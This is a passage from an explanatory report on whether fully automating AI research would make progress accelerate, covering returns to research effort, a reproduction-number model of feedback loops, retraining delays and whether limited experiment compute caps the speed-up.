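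Forethought then simulated how far AI would progress with no growth in computing power. It estimated about a 60 percent chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, and Forethought attributes half of that pace to growing computing power. Without that growth, three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

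These percentages would be nearly the same if progress never accelerated after the simulation's initial jump in speed, so they are weaker evidence about feedback than they seem. The jump occurs because full automation replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes that this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If the pace then stayed constant, a sixfold jump would be enough for three years of progress in one year, and a twentyfold jump would be enough for ten. Under Forethought's assumptions, the chances of jumps at least that large are about 60 and 17 percent, respectively.

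The acceleration in the median case is slight. Each doubling of software takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, and *r* falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its assumed ceiling. The initial jump might also be smaller in practice, since weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, project much faster acceleration. They use estimates from three areas of AI research in which each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, so progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their result differs mainly because doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast in their calculation, compared with Forethought's median of 1.2 times. It is hard to believe that doubling a team would more than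 double its progress, since its members duplicate some work and need the same chips. The estimate of a year and a half is therefore a poor guide to timing, even if *r* is above 1.

### More researchers or better ones

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the mathematics of these loops, points out that models based on computing efficiency describe a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows without limit but they need not become any smarter. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

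Tadepalli objects that if all research labour were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

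Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The estimate for capability uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1.

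Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the data are too noisy. The simulations are more useful for showing what affects the result. Progress never accelerated by itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, but it did in 85 percent of those with the fastest growth.

Tadepalli's result does not contradict the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They ask whether today's models help research enough for progress to accelerate now, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent rate. Progress might accelerate later even if today's models don't yet help enough.

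### Ho and Whitfill's objection

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates Chan, Winter and colleagues used, think neither the data nor the Jones model can settle the question. They estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent range runs from 0.7 to 2.1 for vision and from 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

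One study measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. Using OpenAI's staff and computing power instead gave an estimated return just below 1, but this ignores everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise the estimate. The measure of results is no better, because the study had only an average rate of progress for each field and had to assume it was constant.

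They also doubt that a model built for economies growing by a few percent a year applies when the research workforce multiplies a thousandfold. In the Jones model, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, tries to fix this by adding to the model the tools that let many researchers divide up work and combine the results. If those tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation raises the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

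The estimates of *r* also assume that more thinking can keep producing progress without more experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiment compute supplied two-thirds of research effort and stopped growing, all their estimates would fall to a third of their current values, which would put them below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

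Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to replace the historical estimates. A laboratory could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones, or run a test like the one Millidge proposed to measure how much progress comes from data. Academics can run some of these experiments, but only a few companies can afford a test at the largest scale.

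AI agents would make some of the experiments cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human teams with agents in experiments that vary the amounts of labour and computing power. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many researchers a laboratory can use at once.

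### Narrow acceleration

An AI system could become much better at improving AI without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow capabilities" and abilities useful in the wider economy "broad capabilities". Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because only they feed back into AI research.

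For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them. Suppose the paths sum to 1.2, so that each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by 0.2 percent. If the same gain makes further efficiency gains 0.3 percent less useful for broad capabilities, the growth rate of those capabilities falls by about 0.1 percent even as algorithmic progress accelerates. This could happen if broad capabilities depend on data that AI research cannot produce. For example, an agent can find out within hours whether a kernel is faster, but nobody can learn from a computer alone whether a new drug prevents fractures.

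Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found some evidence of uneven acceleration. Progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It also tests programming, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the acceleration may not extend to all kinds of programming. However, the study had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison, so a change would have been hard to detect.

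The Epoch Capabilities Index might miss an acceleration confined to one field. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own field. A model that had improved only at AI research could therefore make its laboratory much more productive while gaining few points on the index.

Narrow progress could lead to broader progress. An agent trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far less data, or to keep learning while in use, and either would help with many other kinds of work. But agents may also get very good at the improvements benchmarks can measure without ever making discoveries of that kind. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while fields that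 depend on slow or messy evidence advance much as before.

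## How training delays limit acceleration

The conditions for self-sustaining acceleration determine whether each improvement leads to a larger one, but not how soon. A cycle of improvement can take anywhere from hours for a scaffold to years for a chip plant, so a feedback loop can be strong enough to accelerate progress and still do so slowly.

### Strength and speed in an epidemic

Epidemiologists make the same distinction. A disease's reproduction number is the number of people a typical infected person infects. An outbreak grows if it is above one and dies out if it is below one. The generation time is the time between one infection and the infections it causes. *Theoretical perspectives on the infectiousness of Ebola virus disease* (Nishiura and Chowell, 2015) compares Ebola in West Africa with the 2009 influenza pandemic.

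| | Reproduction number | Generation time | Growth rate per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | 1.7 | 15 days | 0.038 | 18 days |
| Influenza | 1.4 | 2.8 days | 0.125 | 5.5 days |

Each Ebola patient infected more people, but influenza spread more than three times as fast. In 30 days Ebola went through two generations, so 100 new cases led to 170 and then 289. Influenza went through nearly eleven generations in the same time, which multiplied the number of new cases by about 37.

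Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call the reproduction number an epidemic's strength and the growth rate its speed. Working out the strength from the speed also requires knowing how long people take to pass the infection on. In the 1990s, HIV in South Africa doubled about every 18 months. Some people pass the virus on within months of catching it, and others about ten years later. If 23 percent of transmission happens early, Dushoff and Park's model gives a reproduction number of about 3.6. If half of it does, the same growth requires only about 2. Measurements of AI progress have the same ambiguity, because a weak feedback loop with a short cycle can produce the same acceleration as a strong loop with a long one.

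### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev applies this idea to improvements in AI. Imagine two identical laboratories, one of which finds an extra improvement that makes its AI systems 1 percent better at research. The question is whether its lead over the other laboratory then grows or shrinks. The answer depends on three quantities, and a fourth sets the pace:

- The potential gain, *a*, is the percentage by which research would become more productive for each 1 percent improvement in the AI, if nothing were lost along the way.
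- The surviving share, *χ*, is the fraction of that gain that makes it through testing, training and deployment into the successor model.
- The hardening, *σ*, is the percentage by which further progress gets harder for each 1 percent improvement.
- The delay, *τ*, is the time before an improvement comes back as more productive research.

The reproduction number is

*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Suppose *a* is 3, half of the gain survives, and *σ* is 1. *R* is then 1.5. The 1 percent lead makes the laboratory's research 1.5 percent more productive, so it pulls further ahead and reaches harder problems than its rival. It stops gaining ground at a lead of 1.5 percent, when the extra difficulty cancels the extra productivity. One delay later, that larger lead starts to raise productivity, and the lead grows towards 2.25 percent. If *R* were 0.8, the lead would shrink towards 0.8 percent and then 0.64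 percent. The threshold of *R* = 1 closely matches the elasticity condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived.

The share of gains that survives can be high even if people do much of the work, as long as they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous system can still have a low share if its ideas keep failing when tested. Gains can also be lost when a company cancels a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, at least until a later model recovers them.

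Improvements also spread between companies, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose a 1 percent gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.7 percent at the same company and 0.5 percent at the other. Each company alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.2. An industry could therefore pass the threshold of one before any company in it does.

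### The limit set by the delay

A laboratory with more staff and chips pulls ahead faster within each cycle. But even if it pulled ahead instantly, its lead would be multiplied by *R* only once per delay. Burtsev's equations therefore put a limit on how fast an amplified gain can grow, however much research effort a laboratory adds:

growth rate < ln(*R*) / *τ*

This limit has the same form as the growth rate of a disease with a fixed generation time. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the limit is 0.81 a year, so the lead takes at least ten months to double. With a delay of one week, it could double in about twelve days.

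These are the fastest possible doublings, and a laboratory's actual doublings may be much slower. The table shows solutions to Burtsev's equation for the example above, assuming capability improves about 2.7-fold a year at the starting level of effort.

| Research effort | Doubling time of the lead, half-year delay | Doubling time of the lead, one-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 28 months | 17 months |
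| 10 times as much | 12 months | 2 months |
| 100 times as much | 10.5 months | 18 days |
| Unlimited | 10.3 months | 12 days |

At the starting level of effort, cutting the training delay from half a year to a week helps only modestly, because finding improvements takes most of the time. At 100 times the effort, the same cut makes the lead double about 18 times as fast. Automation could multiply research effort enormously, so a delay that matters little today could become the main limit after full automation.

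A stronger loop can make up for a longer delay, but the limit rises only with the logarithm of the loop's strength, *R*. Doubling the delay halves the limit, and *R* has to be squared to restore it. If machines did all chip research, the history of Moore's law would suggest an *R*, or reproduction number, of about 5. With a delay of around two years for a new generation of chips, the limit is a doubling every ten months, the same as for a software loop with an *R* of 1.5 and a half-year delay. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that steps involving physical work, such as chip manufacturing, will dampen self-improvement because nobody can speed them up at will. In Burtsev's model, a long manufacturing time slows the chip loop without reducing its *R*.

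Other limits may take effect before the training delay does, such as Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. But copies share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

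### Why fast loops may need slow ones

Scaffold changes that take hours might let a laboratory ignore its slow training runs, but only while their reproduction number stays above one, which is difficult to maintain. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes scaffold changes as fast and easy to reverse but typically specific to a task, so they may do little for the rest of AI research.

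The gains from rewriting the scaffold may also run out. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that if an unchanged model has a ceiling that no scaffold can lift, these gains must eventually shrink towards zero. A laboratory can raise the ceiling only by changing the model.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes a ceiling, and nobody knows how high that ceiling is for research. A rewritten scaffold can let an agent do new things, for example by giving it a way to check its own patches, so gains need not shrink steadily as the agent approaches the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed but not run an experiment that would add scaffold features one at a time to an unchanged model.

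A fixed test can also stop a self-improvement loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study what it calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. Such a process converges. It could continue indefinitely only if the system also improved the standard, and then nothing outside the system would determine what counts as better.

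Burtsev represents the shrinking room for improvement with a hardening that rises as research approaches the limit of its current methods:

*σ* = *β* / (room left)

When half of the room for improvement is gone, further progress gets harder twice as fast. With Burtsev's reference value of 2 for *β*, a starting room of 1 on the model's scale, and a realised gain (*χ* × *a*) of 3, *R* starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when the laboratory has used a third of the room. Amplification then ends, though the laboratory keeps its gains and continues to improve. If a new architecture doubled the original room at that point, *R* would jump to 2.5 and amplification would start again.

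A new model can have the same role for scaffolds and the code that runs models as the new architecture. The pace of progress over several years would then depend on how often better models arrive.

A fast loop can speed up the whole process even if its own reproduction number is below one. In an extension of Burtsev's limit to two loops that improve the same automated researchers, one loop might take a week and have a reproduction number of 0.9, while the other takes half a year and has 0.6. Each would die out alone, but their reproduction numbers sum to 1.5. With unlimited research effort, a lead would double about every three months, compared with ten months if all the feedback went through the half-year loop. If the weekly loop had a reproduction number of 0.5 and the half-year loop had 1.0, doubling would take about six months.

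### When training runs shorten gradually

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, examines how retraining affects acceleration after AI has fully automated AI research. It measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. Davidson's median estimate is very roughly five doublings if better algorithms take effect immediately, but the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

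Retraining adds another step to each cycle. Suppose a laboratory spends 12 months improving its software and 3 months training the next model, for a total of 15. Five doublings of software halve the first step to 6 months, but the cycle still takes 9 months, rather than the 7.5 it would take if training time also halved. To halve the training time, the laboratory needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to shorten the run instead of improving the model.

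With retraining, the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. The slowdown is greater where acceleration would have been very fast. If one software doubling would otherwise double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

This result holds only if laboratories can keep shortening their training runs. If training in the example always took 3 months, software progress could not bring the cycle below 3 months, just as a fixed step limits the speed-up under Amdahl's law. Forethought warns that retraining could slow acceleration much more if engineers cannot split training across enough chips.

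### When automation arrives suddenly

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which AI takes over all AI research at once. Software progress becomes about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but training runs still take as long as before. One version applies every new algorithm immediately. The other uses half of the computing power for research and half for continual retraining, and new algorithms help only as the retraining proceeds. The table shows how many months pass before the equations give infinite capability, though in reality some limit would take over before then.

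| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Training runs start at 30 days | Training runs start at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the middle row, retraining doubles the time acceleration takes when training runs start at 30 days and roughly triples it when they start at 100. In the gradual case, acceleration in the same row would require four doublings instead of three and take only about 30 percent longer.

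The results differ because training runs get shorter at different times. In the gradual case, laboratories have been cutting training times all along, so runs are already short when software progress reaches ten times its old pace. In the sudden case, AI researchers start with software that would double in about 35 days, but the model they run on took 100 days to train. New algorithms make little difference at first because the training done with them is small compared with the 100 days already spent.

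Some of the slowdown in the spreadsheet may come from sharing chips rather than from waiting for training to finish. Halving the computing power for research could by itself double the time, which is as large as the whole effect of retraining with 30-day runs. A laboratory would face the same trade-off in practice.

Recent evidence is mixed on which case is more realistic. Automation has been gradual so far. Claude's share of Anthropic's research has risen over months, and people still supervise all of it. But Epoch AI found that training runs lengthened through 2025, and a frontier run in late 2026 is estimated to take three to five months, at least as long as the longer run in Davidson's model. Laboratories have a reason to shorten their runs once algorithms improve faster, but they might not have time to do so if automation comes within the next year or so.

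Forethought concludes that a software explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs first shrink to about a month or improvements that need no retraining are large. The spreadsheet leaves out those improvements, which include better scaffolds, more efficient inference and post-training. They would bring the time closer to the spreadsheet's estimate without retraining but would not match it, because the underlying model limits how much they can help.

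The note also leaves out the weeks a laboratory spends evaluating a new model. Counting them would make the delay longer. Its gradual analysis does not account for the overlap between research and training.

### What a delay leaves possible

Neither analysis finds that delay alone prevents acceleration. Burtsev's reproduction number does not depend on the delay, *τ*, so a longer delay cannot push it below one. In Davidson's gradual case, progress still speeds up, but retraining means it takes one more doubling to do so.

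A fixed delay rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, where capabilities become infinite in a finite time. If every cycle takes at least a month, at most 120 cycles fit into ten years, and each adds a finite improvement. Capabilities become infinite in Davidson's spreadsheet because better algorithms shorten retraining and there is no minimum retraining time.

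But people may not notice much difference between an infinite explosion and a finite one. In the fastest of Burtsev's scenarios, AI goes from being generally competent at important tasks to being far more capable in under six months, even though feedback takes half a year to arrive. *R* peaks above 5 in this scenario, and the benefits of earlier improvements keep arriving throughout the transition. Without feedback, the same transition takes 72 years. In another scenario, *R* stays far below one, so no gain ever amplifies itself, but feedback still shortens the transition to 53 years.

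These figures are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the potential gain, the rise in the surviving share and the shape of the hardening to illustrate different outcomes, because nobody has measured them directly. The positions of the two ability levels are also illustrative. The baseline speed comes from surveys that put the first level around 2050, and the half-year delay is a plausible guess. The limit of ln(*R*)/*τ* does not depend on those choices, but using it to estimate a date requires a value for *R*, and the available data do not show whether *R* is even above one.

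The delay and the reproduction number may also affect each other. Burtsev notes that the surviving share could fall as research speeds up, because reviewers and experiments cannot keep pace. *From AGI to ASI* similarly suggests that self-improvement could fizzle out because evaluation methods do not scale fast enough at the required quality. A laboratory that shortened its cycle by testing less would raise the speed limit, but it could also lower *R* if faulty changes got into the next model.

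## Whether experiments bring the laboratory bottleneck back

In biology, AI can produce hypotheses in seconds, but researchers still have to grow cells and run physical tests in a wet laboratory. Experiment compute may hold back AI research in the same way. Automated researchers can propose thousands of training methods, but an AI laboratory has to train models on a limited number of chips to find out which methods work. Progress could then reach a limit that more thinking cannot overcome, even with a strong feedback loop and short delays.

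### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. News reports based on investor documents put OpenAI's training costs at $3 billion. Epoch AI added $2 billion for research, after guessing how OpenAI had spread that cost over several years. It then estimated the cost of the final runs of released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

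The main result holds despite these wide ranges. With every figure at the top of its range, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion total.

Final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax, whose budgets were less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share it spent on final runs from 22.6 percent to about 12 percent, which is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the experiments behind those models. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. Of the two, only MiniMax fits this expectation.

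Spending a lot on experiments does not by itself make them a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending equals its effect on output at the margin. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, 1 percent more compute should produce about 0.67 percent more research. But this applies only to small changes, so it cannot be used to predict what a laboratory could do with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips.

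### When researchers can replace experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which a cost-conscious buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

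Suppose researchers and compute have equal weight and *σ* is 0.5. If *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* the amount of experiment compute, both starting at 1, research output is

output = 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*)

Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling only the researchers raises it by a third, and having ten times as many researchers multiplies it by 1.82. With unlimited researchers, the first term disappears and output reaches twice its original level. This is Amdahl's law for a project in which half of the work gets faster.

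The table shows how much research output rises at other elasticities if compute stays fixed and the weights stay equal.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

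Any elasticity below 1 sets a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be too high to matter for a long time. Its height also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of two-thirds and the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited researchers would raise output by only 50%.

Whitfill and Wu show that if *σ* is below 1 and experiment compute is fixed, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping. Progress can then sustain its own acceleration only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that progress would have accelerated even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

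### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money buys more compute per employee, and *σ* can be calculated from the size of that shift. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Where companies did not publish wages, they used job advertisements and salary websites.

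Their first model treats staff and compute as the two inputs. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It therefore replaces compute with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run. If research compute and the largest run both grow tenfold, that number stays the same. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. In theory the elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

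The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Throughout the period, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Buyers spend a larger share on an input that is getting cheaper if it can easily replace other inputs. They also spend a larger share on an input that is getting more expensive if they cannot do without it.

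Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. Epoch AI's 90 percent figure suggests that much of what OpenAI recorded as training was experimentation, so even the boundary between the two is uncertain.

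The assumption is especially damaging to the second model because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed at any laboratory. It also puts the same figures for training compute on both sides of the equation that Whitfill and Wu fitted, which helps explain why it fits almost perfectly.

The first result is fragile too. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but this one changes staff and compute from substitutes to complements. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow research output to rise more than 250-fold.

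Better records from the same period would still describe laboratories that were mostly gaining compute faster than staff, whereas automation would give them far more researchers for each chip. The data also do not distinguish between having more researchers and having better ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. With equal weights, however, twice the researchers would raise output by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46 percent at an elasticity of 2. Managers probably can't guess precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate them much better, but managers have no experience of such a change.

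### Improvements that need large models

Whitfill and Wu's second model would be closer to the truth if small experiments were a poor guide to large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this has been true of many of the most valuable improvements.

Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the innovations they tested, including the move to the Transformer, improved it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for innovations they did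 not test raised the total to about 76-fold.

They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with size. The Transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

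Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 compute budgets, replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer improved efficiency 352-fold. A corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and data improved it a further 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of a total gain of about 3,360-fold. That total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, perhaps because it leaves out improvements in training data.

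The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, so a small error in the trend would change it considerably. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if researchers put as much work into tuning them as they have into tuning Transformers.

If the finding is right, holding compute fixed would slow progress, because part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from running the same algorithms at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs as training runs get bigger, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two.

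Fixed compute would also make new methods harder to find. A method that would greatly improve a large model may improve a small one only modestly, or make it worse. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might therefore discard a method as important as the Transformer. Drug researchers have a similar problem, since a drug's effect on cells in a dish may not match its effect in a patient.

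Cunningham and colleagues reply that laboratories looked for methods suited to huge runs because their compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would have good reason to look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today.

The NanoGPT contest offers some support for this reply, since contestants made training a small model about 31 times as fast on fixed hardware. But they could borrow methods that others had already found, so the gain overstates how fast people discover new methods at that scale.

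### Experiments that wait for other experiments

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory may be unable to run all its experiments at once. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing, where a company that doubles its workers and machines can make at least twice as many products by doing the same thing twice. If two research teams do the same work, the second copy of their discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if a laboratory can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

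Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs three one-week experiments in a row, and researchers use each result to choose which of ten designs to try next. The project takes three weeks. A laboratory with enough chips could finish in one week by running the first experiment and every possible follow-up at the same time, but it would need to run 111 experiments instead of three. For a sequence of ten experiments, it would need to run more than a billion.

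More chips let a laboratory run more sequences at the same time, but shortening each sequence takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Extra furnaces would likewise let the battery laboratory in Berkeley run more sequences at once without shortening each one.

Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. A million automated researchers would need a million different plans and a way to learn from one another's results. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. The tools available at any given time limit how much research effort a laboratory can use.

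Better tools can raise that ceiling. Replacing people with AI might raise it a great deal at once, because copies of an AI are easier to coordinate than people. After that, the ceiling would depend on how fast the tools improve.

To illustrate Trammell's three cases, suppose that each time algorithms become four times as efficient, a laboratory can run four times as many researchers, and further progress becomes twice as hard.

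| How fast the tools improve | Usable researchers after each fourfold gain | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the workforce grows | 4 times as many | Doubles |
| More slowly than the workforce, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty | 3 times as many | Rises by half |
| Just fast enough to match the growing difficulty | Twice as many | Stays the same |

In the last case, automation can still speed up progress greatly at first, but the rate of progress then stops rising. Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of such tools, so historical growth rates give little indication of how fast the tools would improve if researchers were plentiful.

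### Ways around a shortage of compute

A well-known version of the compute objection uses an estimate from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. If the same were true of AI research, unlimited researchers could make software progress at most about six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that AI research can get around a shortage of compute in ways that aren't available to a factory.

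Davidson points out that such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold. Automation could change that ratio by a factor of many thousands. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find new ways to use whatever they have in abundance. A factory may need years to reorganise, while automated researchers might need only days or weeks.

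They could do so by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, designing each to reveal more, and choosing better ideas to test. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as scaffolds. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work, whereas the standard formula assumes that a shortage of compute holds back all of them.

Factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. That would be a large effect for a change that adds no chips, but only eight people answered, and none of them had seen such a situation.

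Another reply in Forethought's note is that the bottleneck is the number of experiments, not compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability, and it can also run twice as many researchers. When both inputs double, research output doubles at any elasticity, even zero, so the formula's ceiling applies only when one input stays fixed.

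This reply fails if researchers can learn only from frontier-sized experiments. Better algorithms improve the largest training run and the experiments that imitate it equally, so the same chips can still run only the same number of these experiments. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can effectively run a thousand times as many. They hold this advantage constant, but AI could increase it by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

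Davidson also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, Davidson argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

The argument is good evidence against the most extreme view, that extra researchers are useless without more frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that limited compute slows progress. Laboratories were hiring quickly during those years, and the new researchers could have made up for some of the missing experiments. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using existing methods in ever larger training runs, so the growth in compute may have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

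Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If so, a lack of compute would slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion only a little, but could slow the later stages considerably. With 1,000 times the research labour, progress would be 10 times as fast at the low end of that range and 32 times as fast at the high end. With 100,000 times the labour, it would be 20 and 316 times as fast.

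The range depends partly on Davidson's view that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible. Someone who thinks even perfect researchers would soon run short of experiments has no reason to accept that view. Davidson is also cautious about the result, estimating a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

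### Experiments that get shorter

Cells in a culture divide at their own pace, whatever biologists discover, but AI research can shorten its own experiments.

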